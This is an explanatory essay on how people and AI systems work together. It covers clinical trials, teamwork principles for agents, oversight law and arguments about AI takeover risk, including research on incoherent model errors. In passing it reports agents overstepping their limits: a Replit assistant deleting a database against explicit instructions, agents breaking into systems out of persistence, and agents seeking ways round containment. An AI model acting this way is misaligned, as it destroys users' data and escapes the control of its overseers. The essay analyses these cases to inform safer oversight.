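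Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44 per cent less reading to do and found 29 per cent more cancers. In the final results, published in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer were correctly given the all-clear.

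The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, so the trial does not establish the 12 per cent cut in AusDoc's headline. It was designed only to rule out a rise of 20 per cent or more, which it did.

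The extra detections may also overstate the benefit. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this gap. Some of the extra cancers might also have otherwise shown up only at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm.

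MASAI is strong evidence that AI can take over most second readings without a detectable loss. It cannot show that radiologists and AI do better together than either does alone, because no group had its scans read only by AI. It compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it, which is the comparison a hospital that already pays for two readings needs.

### Primary care in Kenya

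Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, practitioners with three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual roles by having OpenAI's language model GPT-4o review the clinician's work. The model reads the notes as the officer completes each part and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must open a red warning before they continue, but they make the final decision. In a Michigan Public report (2026), an officer named Njeri says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

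*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The reported figures imply that about a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error. With that many errors to correct, even an imperfect reviewer can easily pass the break-even test. The researchers were mainly from Penda and OpenAI, and the doctors judged written records, which can improve more than the care itself. In the group with AI, 3.8 per cent of patients reported that they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

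In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officers did not. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI and found no sign that the tool had harmed patients.

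Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red warnings, and the experts rated 92 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 634 of those they had rated the advice safe and appropriate. Any benefit from the tool might therefore have been larger if officers had followed more of its good advice.

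Like MASAI, the trial had no group treated on the AI's advice alone. It therefore tests whether the model helps a clinical officer, but not whether an officer using the model does better than the model alone. A system that only reads notes would miss anything the officer didn't write down. Njeri heard the infant's heart through a stethoscope, so the model depended on her for that evidence.

### Why field results can look better

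Much of the contrast between laboratory and field results comes from what the studies compare human-AI teams with. MASAI and both Penda studies compared AI-supported care with care without AI, and by that standard the laboratory results are good too. The discouraging average in the meta-analyses comes from comparing the team with either the person or the AI alone, whichever does better. A field study that made the same comparison might also find a loss.

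Results also depend on which outcomes researchers measure. Detecting more cancers or writing better notes is easier than improving patients' health, and in both MASAI and the Penda trial the measures closest to health showed no clear difference. Organisations are also more likely to try and publicise tools that already look promising.

For other reasons, people and AI may really cooperate better at work than in experiments. Clinicians often have information that the AI lacks, while participants in an experiment often have only the same information as the AI. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

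Professionals also have time to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the earlier meta-analysis and found that participants in most of the experiments were never told whether their answers were right. Results were somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the first study, which suggests officers learned to avoid the mistakes the tool flagged.

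Employers can also keep improving a tool, and an experiment that tests one fixed design for an hour will miss the resulting gains. Officers had to request feedback from Penda's first version, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic, adjusted how serious a problem had to be to trigger a red warning, and encouraged officers to use the tool. Korom and colleagues found larger effects after that encouragement began.

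Laboratory experiments may overstate how much human reviewers help, because they often use AI that is wrong in a fifth of cases or more, which gives reviewers many errors to correct. If a deployed system errs in 1 per cent of cases, reviewers as good as those in the seven clinical studies would do more harm than good if they checked everything.

### What would settle the matter

A decisive study would compare four arrangements on the same kind of work: people alone, AI alone, people who review every AI answer, and people who handle only the cases the AI passes to them. Errors would be as common as they are in everyday work, and the people would be professionals who had used the system for months. Researchers would record how serious each error was and how long each arrangement took.

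A hospital can test how well an AI does alone without putting patients at risk. It can run the system without showing doctors the answers, then compare those answers with what the doctors decided and what happened to the patients. In screening, doctors would also have to follow up some cases that only the AI had flagged, or nobody would learn whether it was right.

Patient outcomes are the hardest to measure. Epocrates reports that detecting modest health gains in a setting like Penda's would take more than 100,000 patients. Measuring c and f is much easier, because the AI's answer and the reviewed decision can be compared on the same case. If an AI system errs in 1 per cent of cases and its reviewers correct 60 per cent of errors and spoil 2 per cent of right answers, a sample of about 1,200 cases has roughly an 80 per cent chance of showing that review adds errors. The sample must be larger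 when the numbers of errors corrected and added are closer, and somebody has to establish the right answer for each case. An employer could repeat the check for every new version of the system.

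## What good cooperation demands of machines, people and employers

Developers decide what an agent shows its users and how easily users can stop it. Users can learn where it fails, and employers decide how much time they have to check its work. These choices affect how many errors do harm, even if the error rate stays the same.

### The requirements of teamwork

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) asked what automation would need to work with people as a member of a team. They started with how people work together. People who act together have an agreement, usually unspoken, which the paper calls the Basic Compact. Under it, each person works towards the common goal, repairs misunderstandings, and warns the others before dropping out. They must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and they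 need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions.

Common ground takes effort to maintain. During an Army exercise, a brigade commander phoned a member of his staff to make sure they had seen an important change on a shared display. Everyone had the same information on the display, but the commander couldn't tell from it who had noticed the change.

The ten challenges apply these ideas to machines. The table gives an example of how a present-day coding agent could meet each one.

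| Challenge | What a coding agent could do |
|---|---|
| Keep to the Basic Compact | Report that it cannot finish a job, instead of returning half of it as complete |
| Model the other participants | Keep track of what the user has changed by hand and why |
| Be predictable | Stay within the plan it gave, and announce any departure from it |
| Be directable | Stop at once when told to, from a phone as well as a computer |
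| Reveal status and intentions | List what a command will change before running it |
| Interpret signals | Pause when the user starts editing the same file |
| Negotiate goals | Point out that two instructions conflict and ask which matters more |
| Plan collaboratively | Let the user change one step without restarting the job |
| Manage attention | Show an irreversible step separately from routine ones |
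| Control the cost of coordination | Combine harmless requests into one, and look up what it can |

The list comes from expert judgement and cases in aviation and the military, so it is a better guide to what can go wrong than to which requirement matters most. Some of the requirements conflict. Klein and colleagues note that an agent that adapts to its user becomes harder to predict, which may make the user reluctant to adapt in return. An agent that reports everything is easy to observe but wastes its user's attention.

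Their example of icing on an aircraft wing shows how hard it is for a machine to judge how much to tell people. Automation can compensate for the uneven lift without telling the crew, who may learn of the problem only when the system is close to its limits and they have to take over an aircraft already in difficulty. An alarm with a fixed threshold usually sounds too early or too late. A coding agent that retries a failing step twenty times before mentioning it creates a similar problem.

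In 2004, no automation could enter fully into the Basic Compact, and Klein and colleagues expected future agents to resemble a young child or a novice who takes instructions too literally. Language models have removed part of this difficulty, because an agent can now ask a question or describe its plan in ordinary words. But describing a plan does not bind the agent to follow it. The Replit assistant mentioned earlier deleted a database against explicit instructions.

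Klein and colleagues also describe a safeguard that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. A person can set rules, called policies, that limit what the agent may do, and can change them while it works. Software outside the agent enforces them. Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait for approval, but a rule in her email system that blocked deletions would still have worked.

### Observable, predictable and directable

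Ten requirements are a lot for a designer to handle. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already named two as fundamental. Users must be able to see what an agent is doing and will do next (observability), and to redirect it easily when they see a need to (directability). In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) added predictability, which means that others can rely on the agent's future actions when they plan their own.

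All three requirements apply to the person as well as the machine. The machine needs to observe relevant facts about the person, and sometimes to direct the person, for example with a warning. Johnson and colleagues do not want designers to maximise any of the three, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. The right amount depends on where the person and the machine rely on each other.

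To find those places, a designer divides the job into steps and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each requires. The designer then rates how well each team member could do each step and how much the others could help. Help may be essential, as when a robot cannot lift a heavy object alone, or optional but useful, as when a person confirms that the object a robot has found is a coffee mug. Johnson and colleagues suspect that optional help often separates great teams from good ones.

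In Grigorev's clean-up, the method shows that choosing what to delete required his knowledge. His agent could list and delete components faster than he could, but only he knew which site was live. He therefore needed to see which components the agent had selected and be able to change the selection before the deletion began. A request to approve a single "destroy" command let him refuse but hid which components would be deleted.

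Johnson's institute used the method to prepare for the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest for simulated disaster-response robots, and came first among 26 teams. The result is encouraging, but a strong team may have won for many other reasons.

### Updates that undo what users have learned

People learn to predict a system by using it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95 per cent accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital soon after going home. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

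Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, checks an AI system's predictions only for the younger ones, and catches 80 per cent of the errors among those she checks. If the old version makes all of its 50 errors on younger patients, she misses ten. If the new version makes all of its 20 errors on elderly patients, she misses all 20. The new version makes fewer than half as many errors, but twice as many affect patients.

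Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a game with online workers, in which an AI assistant called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players who accepted its verdict gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the right answer computed, but this earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so players who always accepted its verdict made no money on average. To earn anything, they had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

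Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. Players did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had judged correctly before, players did worse than those whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors.

The size of the penalty helped produce this result. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, but accepting one unfamiliar error cost 16 cents. Where errors do little harm, or people use the new version for years, higher accuracy could easily be worth the disruption.

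Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained simple models on records of reoffending, loan repayment and deaths in hospital, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The new models were better overall, but their compatibility ranged from only 40 to 76 per cent. Few developers replace a model trained on 200 examples, so real updates may be more compatible.

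Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they penalise in training:

new penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old version got right

A higher λ discourages new errors more strongly. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), tailored updates to individual users. Some variants improved the trade-off by about 10 per cent on average, while others made it worse.

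Users of a commercial language model cannot retrain it this way, but they can run the old and new versions on the same saved jobs. If the number of successes rises from 90 in 100 to 93, the new version may have fixed three failures and broken nothing, or it may have fixed all ten failures and broken seven jobs that used to work. People need a list of the broken jobs to know which of their habits are now unsafe.

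### Agents that have only worked with themselves

An agent can also be a poor partner because it has never practised with people. Developers of game-playing AI often use self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the agent did not expect it.

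*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate. The researchers trained some agents by self-play or with a population of other agents, and others with a model that imitated human players, built from only about 16 recorded games per kitchen.

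Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. Agents trained with the imitation scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best of the other agents in the remaining two. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

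The advantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted to them. If so, the score leaves out the effort the human partners put into adapting.

They also considered whether the imitation might have helped even if it had not resembled a person, because it behaved more erratically than a self-play partner and so exposed agents to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent on many different kitchens to test it.

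Later work has found a larger role for variety in training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) paired agents that had trained separately. In one kitchen, agents averaged 163 points with copies of themselves but only 59 with agents they had not trained with. When the researchers gave the training games a wider range of starting situations, the second score rose to 140, although the agents still practised only with copies of themselves. Much of the original gap therefore came from difficulty with unfamiliar situations rather than an inability to cooperate. No people took part in this experiment.

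Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran a test much like the one Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained agents by self-play on a vast range of generated kitchens, then had 80 people play with them in two difficult kitchens the agents had never seen. These agents scored higher than agents that had trained in those two kitchens with a varied population of partners. They scored lower than the best specialist method, but they bumped into people least and people rated them the better partners.

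Jha and colleagues note that adapting to someone who plays badly can lower the score. An employer who judges an agent only by output might therefore choose one that staff find frustrating, while judging only by satisfaction might reduce output somewhat.

Varied training does not teach an agent what its partner wants. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player who dislikes onions gathers tomatoes for a tomato soup. The agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. Gessler and colleagues built harder kitchens in which partners have different information and must work out how to communicate during the game. Existing training methods struggled with many of these kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) includes a test with 40 people. Scores with human partners were still generally lower than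 scores between agents, which the paper attributes to the players' differing experience.

Language models learn from human writing, so they start with far more knowledge of human habits than these agents had. But developers also train them on tasks that a computer scores with no person involved, which might encourage ways of working that people find hard to follow. A company can check for this by testing an agent with staff who did not choose it or set it up.

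### Signals between partners

The cooks in *Overcooked* share a score, but people and machines may also have interests that partly conflict. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) tested an algorithm called S# in games with such conflicts, which the same two players repeated many times. S# has a set of strategies and an earnings target. It follows one strategy for several rounds, adjusts the target according to the results, and chooses again. It also exchanges short messages with its partner about its plans and its assessment of the partner's behaviour.

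Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and not binding. Across the games studied, S# with its messages was as effective as human players, and its partners could not tell it from a person. S# based its messages on the strategy it was following, so its partners could learn something true about its behaviour from them. A coding agent's account of its plan is useful for the same reason, if it matches what the agent then does.

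In a later study, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that machines were better than people at getting a human partner to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the partner knew they were machines. This suggests that good signals alone will not make people cooperate with a machine. Developers should still disclose that their systems are machines, because users need to know this to judge them.

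### Practising with failures

People rarely learn from everyday use what a good system's failures look like. In the process-plant experiment described earlier, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience failures of the diagnostic aid during training, and only told the others that it could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, although the practice did not remove the problem completely.

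An employer could do the same with an AI agent by giving new users a set of real jobs that include known failures. One job might contain a plausible but invented reference, and another a command that would delete the wrong folder. Users would learn afterwards what they had missed. The set would need new examples after each major update, for the reasons Bansal and colleagues give.

People also need to know where the failures occur. Bansal and colleagues found that players learned Marvin's weaknesses more easily if the pattern involved fewer features and never varied. For example, "wrong about blue squares" is easier to learn than "sometimes wrong about small blue squares". A developer who cannot remove an error can still help by making it consistent, or by having the system decline a whole category of work in which it is unreliable.

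### Keeping the skill to work without the machine

A person who takes over from a machine must still be able to do the work, and Bainbridge warned that this skill fades without use. The best-known evidence from AI in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of quality, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

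*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

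| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The study suggests that doctors who get used to a system that marks suspicious areas may search less carefully when it is off.

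But this was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. The total number of examinations rose 74 per cent, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The mix of patients may also have changed. The last row of the table gives some support to these explanations. Even with AI, doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months before, and a loss of unaided skill does not obviously explain that.

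Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose an ability. The doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention, which would probably be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not for a year, then have all of them read the same recorded examinations without it. Repeating the test after a month of unaided work would help show whether the doctors had lost skill or had just been paying less attention.

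If the work sometimes has to continue without AI, an employer can schedule some unaided cases without waiting for such a study, and track the results for signs of decline. Patients examined without the system may lose its benefit while the doctor practises. Practising on recorded cases avoids that, but cannot cover every part of the job. Employers have less reason to preserve a skill that nobody will ever need for working unaided or for judging the machine's output.

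### Time to review

Even skilled reviewers need time, and AI can leave them less of it by producing more work to review. In a study of 802 software developers, the output of code changes doubled (He et al., 2026). If the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same, they have half as much time for each change.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, 2 per cent of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors. Eight of the 20 errors get through. If output then doubles but reviewing time does not, and hurried reviewers catch only 40 per cent, 24 of the 40 errors get through. That is three times as many, although each change is no more likely to be wrong. Doubling the reviewing time would restore the 60 per cent catch rate, but 16 errors would still get through.

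A manager who counts only completed changes will see that output has doubled but miss the extra errors. Better measures would include how long reviewers spend on each change, how many changes nobody reviews, and how many errors appear after release. If review cannot keep up, the employer can hire reviewers, automate some of the checks or limit the number of changes. Otherwise reviewers have to decide what to skim, usually without any agreement on which risks are acceptable.

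### When a check stops paying

Extra checking can cost more than it saves, even for society as a whole. Suppose an AI system's error rate is 2 per cent, a check catches 60 per cent of errors, and each uncaught error costs $5,000. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000, or $60, so if it costs $40, the employer should check every output. If a new version halves the error rate, the check is worth only $30 and the employer loses $10 on each one.

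The new version still makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. Checking all the outputs would cost $400,000 and prevent 60 errors that would otherwise cost $300,000. An employer who stops checking therefore saves a net $100,000 but lets all 100 errors through, compared with 80 under the old version with full checking. A sensible employer can thus end up accepting more uncaught errors after the machine improves.

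Checking only the riskier outputs can still be worth the cost. Suppose a quarter of the outputs, such as those involving payments, contain 70 of the 100 errors. Checking those 2,500 outputs costs $100,000 and prevents 42 errors worth $210,000, or $84 per check. An automated test that costs a few cents may also be worth running on every output, even if it catches far fewer errors than a person does.

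An employer that stops checking altogether can no longer tell how often the system is wrong. Checking a random 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs would reveal about 12 errors if the error rate were 1 per cent, and about 24 if an update had raised it to 2 per cent. At the 1 per cent rate, checking the sample would cost $80,000 and prevent $60,000 in losses, for a net cost of about $20,000. Any harm from reviewers changing right answers to wrong ones would add to that cost.

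The calculation depends on who pays for the errors. If $4,000 of each $5,000 loss falls on customers, a check at the 2 per cent error rate is worth $60 to everyone together but only $12 to the employer. The employer will therefore skip a $40 check that would do more good than it costs. Making the employer liable for the full loss would correct the incentive. A legal duty to check might also correct it, if the check works.

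### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include those that sort job applications or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

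These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

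Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that duties of this kind can do harm. He compared what 41 policies asked of human overseers with the evidence on what people can do, and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them. The policies still make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the overseer as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the overseer may also take the blame for decisions that the agency and the developer made.

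Much of the evidence on automation bias supports the first part of his argument. Uber's test car, for example, had a human overseer with full authority to brake. That arrangement would have satisfied a law that required only a person's presence.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that Article 14 requires more than a person's presence. It requires the developer to provide the information and controls that person needs, and several of its requirements resemble observability and directability. Human oversight also sometimes works. Doctors in some of the clinical studies improved on the AI's results, and a person who can stop a system or reverse a decision is useful even if they cannot catch every error. If the duty were abolished, the flawed systems would remain, and someone refused a loan by mistake might find no one with the power to correct it.

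The reply is convincing about the power to intervene, but less so about catching errors. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, so an organisation could provide the right screens, training and stop button and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, present evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they begin.

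That proposal is compatible with keeping Article 14, and regulators could apply part of it to private companies. A bank that relies on staff to correct a lending system could test them on past applications with known errors, under normal time pressure, and report how many errors they corrected and how many correct decisions they made wrong. If the staff caught few of the errors, the bank could not count their approval as a safeguard and would have to change the system, change the working conditions or stop using the system.

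## Whether AI must be flawless to be dangerous

A machine can seem unlikely to threaten people if it needs them to catch its mistakes. In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Some answered that fears of powerful AI were premature because machines could still do so little. Others expected machines to overcome their limits at an unknown date and wanted people to start preparing.

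### Performance and competence

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) argued that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it has the wider abilities of a person who can do that thing. A brilliant human chess player can explain why moves are good and teach others to find them. The chess programs of the time played better than any human but could do neither, and Brooks thought that improving their play would not bring them closer to doing either.

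His other example was a program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The program could not have told a robot where to reach to pick the baby up, and a collage of baby parts could have fooled it. Brooks concluded that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded" and compared them to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives. MIT News quotes him making the same point about humanoid robots.

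Some of these examples are out of date, since image models can now outline the baby and a language model can discuss a chess move in plain English. Brooks's warning still holds, because a good score on one task shows little about what a system can do on other tasks. But the warning doesn't show that the system is harmless. A chess program can beat its opponent without understanding what chess is, and an agent that can break into computers can do damage without understanding what a company is. The warning is a reason not to assume that a system with one dangerous skill has all the skills it would need to take control from people.

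### Long plans and opponents

Another reason for calm is that the chance of a ruinous mistake grows with the length of a plan. Suppose a harmful plan takes 500 steps, and a system has a 1 per cent chance of making a ruinous mistake at each one. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Opponents reduce that chance further, because they are looking for mistakes and may need to notice only one.

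The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned whether a very intelligent machine would stick to a plan. In a classic example of the danger from AI, the owner of a paperclip company tells an AI system to maximise production, and it overthrows governments and covers the Earth in paperclip factories. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that the example assumes a "supercoherent" machine, one whose every action serves a single goal. People are apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and undermine their own projects. He suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently.

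The calculation is very sensitive to the error rate. If the chance of a ruinous mistake falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the system completes the plan 61 per cent of the time. If the chance stays at 1 per cent but the system corrects 95 per cent of these mistakes before they do any damage, it completes the plan 78 per cent of the time. Nobody has shown that current agents correct themselves that well on long jobs, and researchers still disagree about how often they recover.

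Running many copies of an AI system also raises the chance that one succeeds. If 700 agents each make one independent attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 per cent. The extra attempts matter for a burglary, where one way in is enough, but help less when each failed attempt alerts the defenders.

In a discussion of *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant said that people sabotage themselves and still control the Earth. Gorillas depend on human decisions, even muddled ones. On this view, a system's inconsistency protects people only if it cancels the system's other advantages over them.

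### The worry that machines will make too few mistakes

In *Not Buggy Enough* (2015), the behavioural scientist Michael Norton had the opposite worry about errors, fearing that perfectly self-correcting machines would miss the insights that people gain by accident. Microwave cooking began after Percy Spencer, a Raytheon employee, noticed that his chocolate bar had melted near a machine that generated microwaves. Charles Goodyear discovered how to make rubber weatherproof after dropping some on a hot stove. A machine built only to avoid such accidents might have prevented both discoveries. Norton also admired scientists such as Galileo and Darwin for stubbornly resisting accepted explanations.

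Spencer's accident was useful because he recognised what it meant, so a machine would need that ability as well as accidents. Developers can already supply the accidents, for instance by having a language model choose its words partly at random. The examples are also selective, since few people remember the stubborn scientists who were wrong. Norton worries about lost discoveries, not safety, but the persistence he admired can be dangerous in an agent. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of a break-in by its agents in July 2026.

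### Enough competence to do harm

In *A Difficult Topic*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) called machines "very bad at thinking" outside narrow domains. He still thought they would probably surpass people one day, and that people should take a wide range of dates seriously because there was little information about when. He added that superintelligence, meaning AI that thinks better than people do, could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

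Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that because developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, a system may end up with aims that nobody chose. If it is also far more capable than people, they expect it to win any conflict.

Neither argument requires a flawless machine. A chess player who blunders can still win every game against people who blunder more. Both arguments require developers to build systems much more capable than people, and the worst outcome also requires those systems to have harmful aims and people to fail to control them. Today's error rates are poor evidence about any of this. For example, whether or not a customer-service agent issues wrong refunds, we can learn little from it about the aims of a much more capable successor.

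Smaller disasters require much less, and an error alone can cause one. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg because it failed to predict her path, not because it had a goal that conflicted with hers. Giving an unreliable system more access or running more copies of it increases the harm, even if its error rate stays the same.

### Accidents in complex systems

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained how minor faults can combine to cause a serious accident. He thought two features of some technologies made such accidents likely. One is interactive complexity, in which the parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, in which one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he expected them to happen sooner or later even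 if everyone tried hard to be safe. His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

When a company runs thousands of AI agents on shared software, the agents can affect one another through files and tools, and they act faster than people can read what they are doing. Adding a safeguard does not always help, because it too can interact with the rest of the system in unexpected ways.

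Perrow's theory does not show how often such accidents will happen, and some complex systems have very good safety records. Airlines, for example, became about five times safer in the three decades after 1980, while cockpits became more automated. The theory was also about failures of equipment and organisations, whereas AI agents sometimes look for ways round the barriers that contain them.

### Random and recurring errors

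How much harm errors do, and how easily people can remove them, depends partly on whether the same errors recur. Suppose two agents each fail 30 per cent of their runs on a set of tasks. One always fails the same 30 per cent of the tasks, while the other has an independent 30 per cent chance of failing on each run of any task. Their owner runs every task five times and takes the majority result.

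The vote makes no difference to the agent with recurring errors, because all five runs agree. For the agent with random errors, the vote fails only if at least three runs fail:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

| | Recurring errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with one run | 30% | 30% |
| Failures with a vote over 5 runs | 30% | 16% |
| Failures with a vote over 21 runs | 30% | 3% |

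Voting has limits even when errors are random. If the agent failed 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote over five runs would raise its failure rate to 68 per cent. Voting also requires results that can be compared and actions that can wait until the vote. For example, it can't protect a database that the agent can delete during a run.

Random errors make a harmful plan less likely to succeed, but they are also the easiest for a group of agents to remove by comparing results. Recurring errors are harder to remove this way. If the recurring error is that an agent pursues something its developer never intended, every copy of that agent may pursue it.

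### The "Hot Mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is random. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the paper's authors, and the work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic in the summer of 2025. The paper divides error into a recurring part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

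If each success scores 1 and each failure 0, and error is the average squared distance from 1, the agent that fails at random has an error of 0.3. Its average score is 0.7, so bias² is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and the variance is the remaining 0.21. Its incoherence is therefore 70 per cent. The agent that always fails the same tasks has no variance, so its incoherence is zero.

Hägele and colleagues used a score of this kind for software tests. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on probabilities. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included fixing real software and answering questions about graduate-level science, general knowledge, and safety (for example, whether a model would accept changes to its objectives). In most experiments, they collected at least 30 answers to each question.

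In all the tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Hard questions tend to take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Errors in the longer half were more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. However, telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the extra time let them correct themselves.

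On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. The larger networks made smaller errors, but bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

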